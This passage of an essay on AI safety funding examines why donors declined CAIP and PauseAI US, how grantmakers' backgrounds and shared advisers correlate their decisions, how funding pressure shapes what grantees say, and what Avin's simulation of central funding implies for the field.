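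Thomas Larsen, a co-founder and the first chief executive, left in the spring of 2024, less than a year after the launch. Green-Lowe later agreed with a commenter who thought this departure was the reason CAIP lost its funding. Green-Lowe said Larsen had found politics harder than he expected, doubted that CAIP could succeed before superintelligence arrived, and preferred research and writing. Donors had good reason to take Larsen's departure seriously, but if several of them refused mainly because of it, the six refusals weren't independent and should count as closer to one piece of evidence.

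CAIP's record in Congress was also mixed. In under two years it held 406 meetings with congressional staff, and three offices accepted its changes to their draft bills, but none of those bills passed. Donors could reasonably disagree about whether that was worth the $1.6 million a year the group cost, so it would be surprising if they all reached the same answer without talking to each other or to the same people.

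### PauseAI US

PauseAI US wants an international treaty to pause the development of the most advanced AI. It organises protests, some outside AI companies' offices, and lobbies Congress. Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist by training, founded and runs the group. She first campaigned on her own, presumably with the money Lightspeed Grants recommended in 2023 for the "Elmore AI Moratorium Movement".

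In late 2024 PauseAI US had only enough money to last until the end of the year, and it asked the public for $150,000 to cover the next six months. In its Manifund entry, the group wrote, "SFF main round did us dirty!" Around the same time, the Effective Altruism Forum was holding a vote on where to donate. In *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*, Elmore told voters that the group had no big funders and that Open Philanthropy would not fund it "for political reasons."

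Small donors evidently liked PauseAI US better than the institutions did. Individuals gave $100,000 in response to the appeal. Greg Colbourn gave one Bitcoin, which made up most of the total at that winter's prices. PauseAI US also led every other group working on existential risk in the forum's early voting, according to a supporter who raised his donation because of that lead.

Elmore later said the group had many funders, including SFF and the Future of Life Institute (FLI). She blamed Open Philanthropy alone for wasting her time and claimed it wanted Anthropic to win.

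Published records support only part of this account:

- **The 2024 refusal.** PauseAI US is missing from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 recommendations. Its complaint about the "main round" suggests that it had already received a speculation grant, as nearly all applicants in the full round do. The list can't confirm this, because it shows speculation grants only for applicants that also won a recommendation.
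- **Later money from SFF.** PauseAI US is also missing from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 list. The 2026 grants went to PauseAI Global and PauseAI's German branch. PauseAI US is a separate legal entity from PauseAI Global, so those grants don't confirm Elmore's claim. A later speculation grant might explain it.
- **Money from FLI.** The Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) lists a recommended grant of $200,000 to raise public awareness and build community engagement. The page dates from 12 May 2026.
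- **Open Philanthropy's motives.** Elmore's explanation is an accusation that the grant lists can't settle. Moskovitz's 2026 grant to PauseAI Global makes it less likely that he refuses every group with this message, though it doesn't show why Open Philanthropy turned her down two years earlier.

In the comments on *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (2024), a member of another group that had applied to SFF called PauseAI probably harmful on balance, "especially PauseAI US". The commenter's own group had received a speculation grant but nothing yet from the S-process. The commenter thought this should make donors think somewhat less of the group's work, but also expect an extra dollar to help it more. The same reasoning applies to PauseAI US. If SFF refuses a group, a small donor has reason to doubt the group, but also knows that SFF won't fund its work.

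### Why donors refuse together

The best-documented reason donors all pass on the same group is that they rely on the same advisers. An SFF recommender who considered CAIP told Green-Lowe they weren't a Washington insider and had mainly deferred to people who were. Other donors had heard from third parties that CAIP was a poor opportunity. Green-Lowe gathered from private conversations that some of the people donors consult are junior, such as first-time congressional fellows who recently moved to Washington.

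A donor who knows little about Congress ought to ask someone who knows more, and donors who get good advice will often agree because the advice is right. The danger is that two donors may rely on the same adviser without realising it. Donors seldom publish whom they consulted, so a rejected applicant can't find out whether this happened.

*We're building grantmaking.ai* describes a public database of AI safety groups looking for money, with a "trust and signal layer" to help donors judge them. The project is starting with $1 million in grants of $5,000 to $50,000. A database like this could introduce groups to donors who would otherwise never have met them. It could also lead many donors to reject a group because of one mistaken rating, even on a platform such as Lightcone Commons, where no donor can veto another's grant.

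#### The census of grantmakers

Green-Lowe attributes this to grantmakers' similar backgrounds. He read the public profiles of staff who work on AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the LTFF and SFF, leaving out SFF's anonymous recommenders. He found one person with clear expertise in political advocacy, five borderline cases and ten people with minor experience, such as internships. He counted each borderline case as half an expert and each person with minor experience as 15% of one, for a total of five experts. A similar calculation gave 19 researchers, or almost four for every advocate.

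He also estimated that organisations working on US AI governance employ three researchers for every advocate. He thought the two ratios were similar because grantmakers fund the kind of work they know.

If all five borderline cases were advocates, there would be about two researchers for every advocate, and if all five were researchers, there would be almost nine. Researchers outnumber advocates either way, so the finding about staff is fairly solid.

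The finding about bias is weaker, because donors who already preferred research may have hired researchers for that reason. SFF was one of the five funders in the census, yet it has supported several lobbying groups, including CAIP. A better test would compare how grantmakers with and without political experience rate the same applications. Even if grantmakers are biased towards research, that doesn't mean they count an applicant's alarm about AI against it.

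Tax law can produce the same pattern without any bias. CAIP was a 501(c)(4), a type of American nonprofit that can lobby freely but can't offer donors a tax deduction. Many foundations can't easily fund such groups. The former CAIP employee was 90% confident that direct lobbying receives between 1% and 15% of AI safety money. PauseAI US has since obtained charitable status, which makes it easier to fund, although its message is more drastic than CAIP's.

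#### Fear of doing harm

Donors have a better reason to copy each other when a project could do damage. If a campaign would be harmful, and each of four donors independently has a 10% chance of mistaking it for a good one, the chance that at least one funds it is about 34%. A donor who wants to fund something that three well-informed colleagues have refused should therefore consider whether they are the one who is wrong.

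Lobbying can do lasting damage, for example by making AI safety the cause of one political party or by helping pass a bad law that Congress never repeals. The former CAIP employee found that fear of such damage was a major reason donors hold advocacy to a high standard. Some donors also worry that a weak group will use up the time and patience of congressional staff.

The same caution can block a good campaign when only one donor in four recognises its merit. The employee argued that AI was becoming a political issue anyway, and that careful advocates might reduce the damage. Nobody the employee consulted thought CAIP had done more harm than good. Fear of causing harm therefore better explains why donors hold lobbying groups to a high standard in general than why they refused CAIP.

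#### Following the largest donor

Small donors often can't investigate a lobbying group themselves. The commenter who distrusted CAIP's appeal said they didn't know enough to judge whether CAIP was offending people or making realistic proposals, so they gave weight to what the large donors had done. Another commenter replied that funding can't become more diverse if everyone follows the large donors without understanding their motives.

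Staff at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) sometimes decline projects they consider good, so a refusal is an unreliable guide to quality. There is less evidence that institutional donors defer to Coefficient Giving. FLI funded PauseAI US after Open Philanthropy turned it down. In CAIP's case, Green-Lowe doesn't name the third parties whose opinions reached the other donors, so we can only guess whether Open Philanthropy influenced them.

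Some potential donors held back because they expected others to hold back too. One liked CAIP's work but thought a donation would be worth much more if the organisation survived, and so was unwilling to give alone. This person would have joined a pact that released the money only once enough others had signed up. Manifund offered a small version of this, paying CAIP nothing unless pledges on the site reached $50,000. But that would have covered only about eleven days of CAIP's costs, too little to assure donors that it would survive.

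CAIP's size made the problem worse. Its budget was more than five times the roughly $300,000 a year that PauseAI US had planned to spend, and one generous supporter could keep PauseAI US going for months. Suppose four donors each accept a quarter of applicants, and a larger group needs grants from at least two of them. Its chance is 26% if the donors judge independently and 25% if they all judge alike. If it needs at least three grants, its chance falls to 5% with independent donors but stays at 25% with donors who agree. A small group with unusual views does best when donors decide independently, but a larger one may do better by persuading an adviser they all trust.

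## What matched funding does to what grantees say

A grantee that needs a donor's approval has a reason to say what the donor wants to hear. Grant lists can't show how often grantees do this, because donors and grantees can come to agree in several ways, most of them honest.

### Four routes to agreement

Suppose a moderate donor funds Harbour Lab, and both say publicly that better testing is the right response to a 20 per cent risk.

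| Route | How they came to agree | What an observer would see |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The lab already thought so, and the donor chose it for that reason. | The lab's view is older than its first contact with the donor and survives the donor's departure. Labs with other views apply and fail. |
| Adjustment | The director privately wants a moratorium but keeps quiet to get the grant. | The lab's public statements shift around the time it applies, while its private ones don't. The old view returns once the lab has money of its own. |
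| Turnover | Staff who wanted a moratorium left, and people who didn't replaced them. | The lab's position changes, but no individual's does. |
| Donor change | The donor used to think testing was useless, and something changed its mind. | The lab's statements stay the same while the donor starts funding work it used to refuse. |

A grantee's statements may match its donor's views because the donor selected a grantee that already agreed, or because the grantee adjusted what it says to suit the donor. Only adjustment rewards insincerity, though a director whom the donor had honestly persuaded would look much the same from outside. Dated public statements help to tell selection from adjustment, but not when a founder has moderated their message from the first day. There is then no earlier statement to compare, so the adjustment looks like selection.

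MIRI's $10 million from Moskovitz is an easier case. MIRI was already publicly calling for a halt before the gift, so the money can't have caused MIRI to take that position. Either Moskovitz chose MIRI because of its position, or he changed his mind about funding people who hold it.

### Evidence that donors influence what grantees say

Here, a record is a grant page or other published document, a first-hand account is somebody's description of what they saw or did, and an inference is a claim about other people's reasons. Most of the accusations against donors include some inference.

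Some of the best evidence that grantees adjust to donors comes from Open Philanthropy's *Managing funder grantee dynamics responsibly*, an undated first-hand account by the donor's staff. They admitted that they got little pushback and that potential grantees often fear losing money if they criticise a funder. When a programme officer remarks that some activity would be good, a grantee will occasionally submit a major proposal to do it, despite having good reasons to think the idea is bad. The admission is believable because staff had little to gain by making it. It concerns grantees' plans more than their beliefs, but an organisation that rewrites its plans after a casual remark might also rewrite what it says about extinction.

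Open Philanthropy told its officers to say when a comment was only a passing thought, to ask grantees directly for complaints, and to get approval before expressing strong interest in a proposal. It also sent grantees a survey they could answer anonymously. These precautions are sensible, but the officer who asks for criticism still investigates the grantee's next grant.

Grantees also adjust when donors tell them too little. Green-Lowe wrote that he never learned how many meetings or press citations CAIP's donors expected for their money. If he had known in 2023, he might have turned down the job or changed CAIP's work to meet those expectations. A grantee that has to guess what will please its donors may assume they are more cautious than they are.

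#### The 2019 guidelines

The most detailed case involves a different kind of pessimism, about whether the future will be good at all. In July 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended $1 million over two years for the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), which focused particularly on preventing future suffering. Open Philanthropy wrote in *Effective Altruism Foundation* that it was ambivalent about this work, which it thought "needs to be communicated about carefully". It said that a major purpose of the grant was to encourage EAF and similar grantees to emphasise goals they shared with people who held other values.

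Simon Knutsson had been a researcher at EAF's research institute and was still listed on its website. Knutsson (2019) reports that one of EAF's directors showed him two unpublished sets of guidelines that July. In one of them, EAF's managers asked people not to promote the idea that the future will probably contain more bad than good, because they feared that people who combined this belief with certain others might do harm. The request covered everything from social media to scholarly papers, and Knutsson understood it to bind anyone EAF employed or funded. He heard that he could probably get money in future if he complied. The director also asked whether he had considered changing the title or abstract of a paper that a journal had already accepted. Knutsson refused, and the director dropped it.

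All of that is a first-hand account. Knutsson's most serious claim, that the grant might not have happened without the guidelines, is an inference from a conversation with an EAF manager. He asked Open Philanthropy whether it had made the guidelines a condition of the grant. By his account, it replied only that it had nothing to add to the grant page, which neither confirms nor denies the claim. Knutsson published his side of the emails. He also had a stake in the dispute, because his paper challenged moral views like those of Nick Beckstead, one of the two Open Philanthropy staff who investigated the grant.

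Beckstead wrote the other set, *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks*, which asked organisations that write about humanity's long-run future to take more account of people whose main concern is suffering. Open Philanthropy and MIRI endorsed it, so the arrangement made requests of both sides. A critic thought the exchange was lopsided, since one side only had to mention some extra practical dangers while the other had to weaken the case for its own values. Someone from EAF replied that both texts let writers represent their views honestly, that most of the people EAF consulted had approved, and that EAF would review its guidelines at the end of the year. EAF then published the guidelines.

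#### Claims about AI grantees

The evidence about AI groups is weaker. Habryka wrote in 2024 that FAR AI had been unhappy with Open Philanthropy for pushing it towards recruiting and training newcomers and away from research it considered important. This is his inference about another organisation's feelings, and it concerns what FAR AI worked on rather than how dangerous it said AI was. The critic who accused Open Philanthropy of restraining people who talked to policymakers also suspected that the 2023 extinction statement would never have appeared if its organisers had been closer to the funder, but nobody can check that.

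Muehlhauser's reply that his grantees disagree with one another is a first-hand account from someone with a stake, but outsiders can check much of it by reading what the grantees publish. Habryka had argued that groups avoid working with conservatives to protect their funding. In *lukeprog's Quick takes*, Muehlhauser offered an explanation that doesn't involve funding pressure, writing that most people in AI governance are left of centre whether or not his organisation funds them. If he is right, a donor could choose grantees without regard to politics and still end up with a mostly left-of-centre list.

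Alarmed donors can also put pressure on grantees. Dickens wants organisations to say loudly that their priority is the danger of misaligned AI, which gives a group that wants his money a reason to be louder. The LTFF manager who thought CAIP was blurring its message about extinction was also asking for more alarm. If CAIP had been trying to please both that manager and congressional staff, it would have had to talk about the same bill in two different ways.

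#### Grantees who disagreed

The clearest test is what happens after a grantee takes a position its funder dislikes.

| Who | The disagreement | What followed | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knutsson | Objected to EAF's guidelines | Asked EAF to remove him from the institute's website 11 days after seeing them | First-hand account. He chose to leave. |
| MIRI | Gave up most of its research to campaign for a halt | Open Philanthropy's grants had apparently stopped by 2024. Moskovitz gave $10 million in 2026. | The gift is on record. Why the grants stopped is an inference. |
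| Lightcone | Habryka attacked Open Philanthropy publicly in 2024 | Open Philanthropy had already dropped most of its work. Moskovitz gave it $3.01 million in 2026. | The gift is on record, so the criticism didn't rule out later funding. |

Knutsson's departure is an example of turnover. He kept his view, but EAF's institute listed one fewer pessimist on its website. An outsider who compared the site before and after might have thought the institute's view had changed.

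Habryka spoke out after Lightcone had lost most of its Open Philanthropy money, so he had less funding to lose by doing so. The most informative case would be a grantee that called for a halt to AI while Coefficient Giving was paying most of its costs, and none of the three did that. If such cases are rare, it may be because grantees in that position are afraid to speak, or because few of them want a halt.

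### What a second donor changes

Suppose Harbour Lab spends $4 million a year, its staff come to believe that testing is hopeless and only a moratorium would work, and moderate donors drop any grantee that says so publicly. If one moderate donor provides all the lab's funding, the lab would lose its whole income by saying what its staff believe. If a moderate donor and an alarmed one give $2 million each, it would lose half, and the alarmed donor may make up some of the difference.

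A second donor with the same views as the first is little help. Two moderate donors giving $2 million each would both leave, and the lab would be as badly off as if it had only one donor. Coefficient Giving has observed that many grantees want only a minority of their money from any one source, but this is reassuring only if the other sources would react differently.

How much funding a grantee risks by changing its position also depends on the pattern of funding. Under strict sorting, it risks a lot whether it becomes more or less alarmed. If the Lantern Campaign came to believe that testing worked, its alarmed donors would leave, and it would have to win over moderate donors who remembered it as an opponent. Under nested funding, the alarmed donors would stay and some moderate ones might join them, so Lantern could soften its position with little risk, but Harbour Lab would still risk a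 lot by hardening its own. The grant records up to the end of 2025 fit nested funding fairly well, which suggests that the pressure then fell mainly on researchers who were becoming more worried. Moskovitz's gifts to MIRI and PauseAI Global in 2026 ought to have eased that pressure a little.

Having donors with different views can also make it harder to learn what a grantee thinks. A group that needs both an alarmed donor and a moderate one may choose wording vague enough to suit both.

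### Avin's simulation of central funding

Donors who choose people they agree with can narrow a field even if every grantee is honest. Avin's 2017 paper, *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration*, simulates how a single funding body affects what scientists discover. It is about science in general, not AI safety specifically.

The simulation represents a research topic as a square grid. Each cell is a possible project, neighbouring cells are similar projects, and a cell's height is the value of the discovery waiting there. Scientists start in random places with grants lasting two to seven years. When a grant ends, the scientist adds the value of that cell to the field's total, moves to the highest cell next to it, and applies for new money against newcomers who start at random places. About one applicant in five succeeds. Avin ran this for 50 simulated years, several times over, under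 different rules for choosing the winners:

- An all-knowing panel funds the applicants on the highest cells. No real panel could do this, so it serves as a benchmark.
- Peer review also funds the highest cells, but rejects any project more than two cells from work that someone has already funded, because the panel can't judge it.
- A lottery picks at random.
- An "old boys" rule renews everybody and admits no newcomers.

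The values change as research goes on. A finished project uses up its cell. A major discovery makes similar projects less valuable and raises a new hill elsewhere on the grid.

On large grids (100 by 100 cells or more), the lottery accumulated much more value than peer review. The panel can see only the areas near past grants, so it keeps funding projects there and leaves the rest unfunded and unexplored. Discoveries use up the value of the familiar areas and create new high-value areas that the panel can't see. With all these changes included, even the all-knowing panel did about as well as the lottery on large grids, because it kept choosing the cells that were best at the time.

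The result depends on how far the panel can see and on how much there is to explore. Peer review improves as panels see further. Avin set the panel's range at two cells partly because of a study of real grant reviewers, whose scores dropped sharply once more than 70% of a proposal's key terms were new. An earlier version of the model, *Centralised Funding and the Division of Cognitive Labour*, found that choosing by past results slightly beat the lottery on small grids. Avin also tested what he called "triage", which gives half the money to the best projects the panel can see and half by lottery to projects it can't. Triage still beat peer review when panels could see four or five cells.

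#### How far it applies to AI safety donors

A donor that funds only people with similar views of the risk resembles a review panel that can judge only familiar work. It understands the next project of a grantee it already supports, but may have no way to judge a proposal that starts from assumptions it rejects. The comparison would fit closely if Coefficient Giving were the only donor.

Donors with different views can each see a different part of the field. Sorting could then widen the range of work that gets funded, even though each donor's own list narrows, because alarmed donors pay for work that moderate ones can't judge. Together the two groups resemble a triage scheme, except that neither group gives its money out at random, so a position that no donor shares still gets nothing. An S-process round in which one enthusiastic recommender can win a large grant for an applicant is probably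 the closest thing in this market to Avin's lottery.

Other differences make the comparison weaker. No project in the simulation does harm, so a lottery can at worst waste a grant, but a real lottery could fund a clumsy lobbying campaign that does lasting damage. His scientists also ignore the panel's preferences when they choose their next project. Real applicants consider them, which would narrow the range of work further than he found. He limits his results to funders who choose projects, but AI safety donors often choose people.

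The biggest difference is that everyone in the simulation finds out what a project was worth when it ends. A finished moratorium campaign or set of safety tests doesn't reveal how much it lowered the risk of extinction, so a donor who wrongly dismissed one could stay wrong for much longer than Avin's panel.

### Claims that nobody checks

The simulated scientists never argue, and each finished project adds its full value to the total. The model therefore can't capture the main worry about matched donors, which is that each camp's mistakes survive because nobody who doubts its views is paying attention.

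Harbour Lab doubts that governments would ever agree to the ban Lantern wants. A donor who shared those doubts would ask Lantern which governments it expected to sign and how those governments would detect violations, while a donor who already agrees with Lantern is more likely to ask about its budget. Harbour Lab gets equally easy questions from its own donors, who may never ask whether a system cleverer than its examiners could pass the tests. Either group could spend years on a plan with a flaw the other could have quickly pointed out.

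Keeping the camps apart is useful for a while. Drawing on earlier models of science, Avin advises limiting contact between groups, since researchers who hear about each other's work too soon can settle on one idea before anyone has tested the alternatives. The separation becomes a problem when there is evidence to compare and neither camp has a reason to look at the other's. It would be better for donors to fund separately but examine the evidence together than to have either a single donor or two closed camps. Lightcone Commons goes some way towards this by letting all its donors read most of the evaluations.

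Pressure from a donor who disagrees can also improve an argument. In the September 2019 version of the guidelines that Knutsson objected to, EAF's managers encouraged writers on fundamental questions to include some of the best arguments against their own positions. Knutsson reasonably saw this as a funder's ally telling pessimists how to write. But a donor who shared their pessimism would have had less reason to ask for those arguments.

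A donor can pay for disagreement more directly. In 2023 Open Philanthropy ran a contest for arguments that might change its views on when transformative AI would arrive and how great the risk of catastrophe was. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft 2023) lists prizes of $25,000 to $50,000 for the winning entries. The prizes reward people for telling a donor that it is wrong, which reverses the usual incentive, at least for writers who trust the judges. They totalled $225,000, according to Open Philanthropy's *AI Worldviews Contest Winners*. That is about 0.06% of what the organisation reported for AI safety in 2025.
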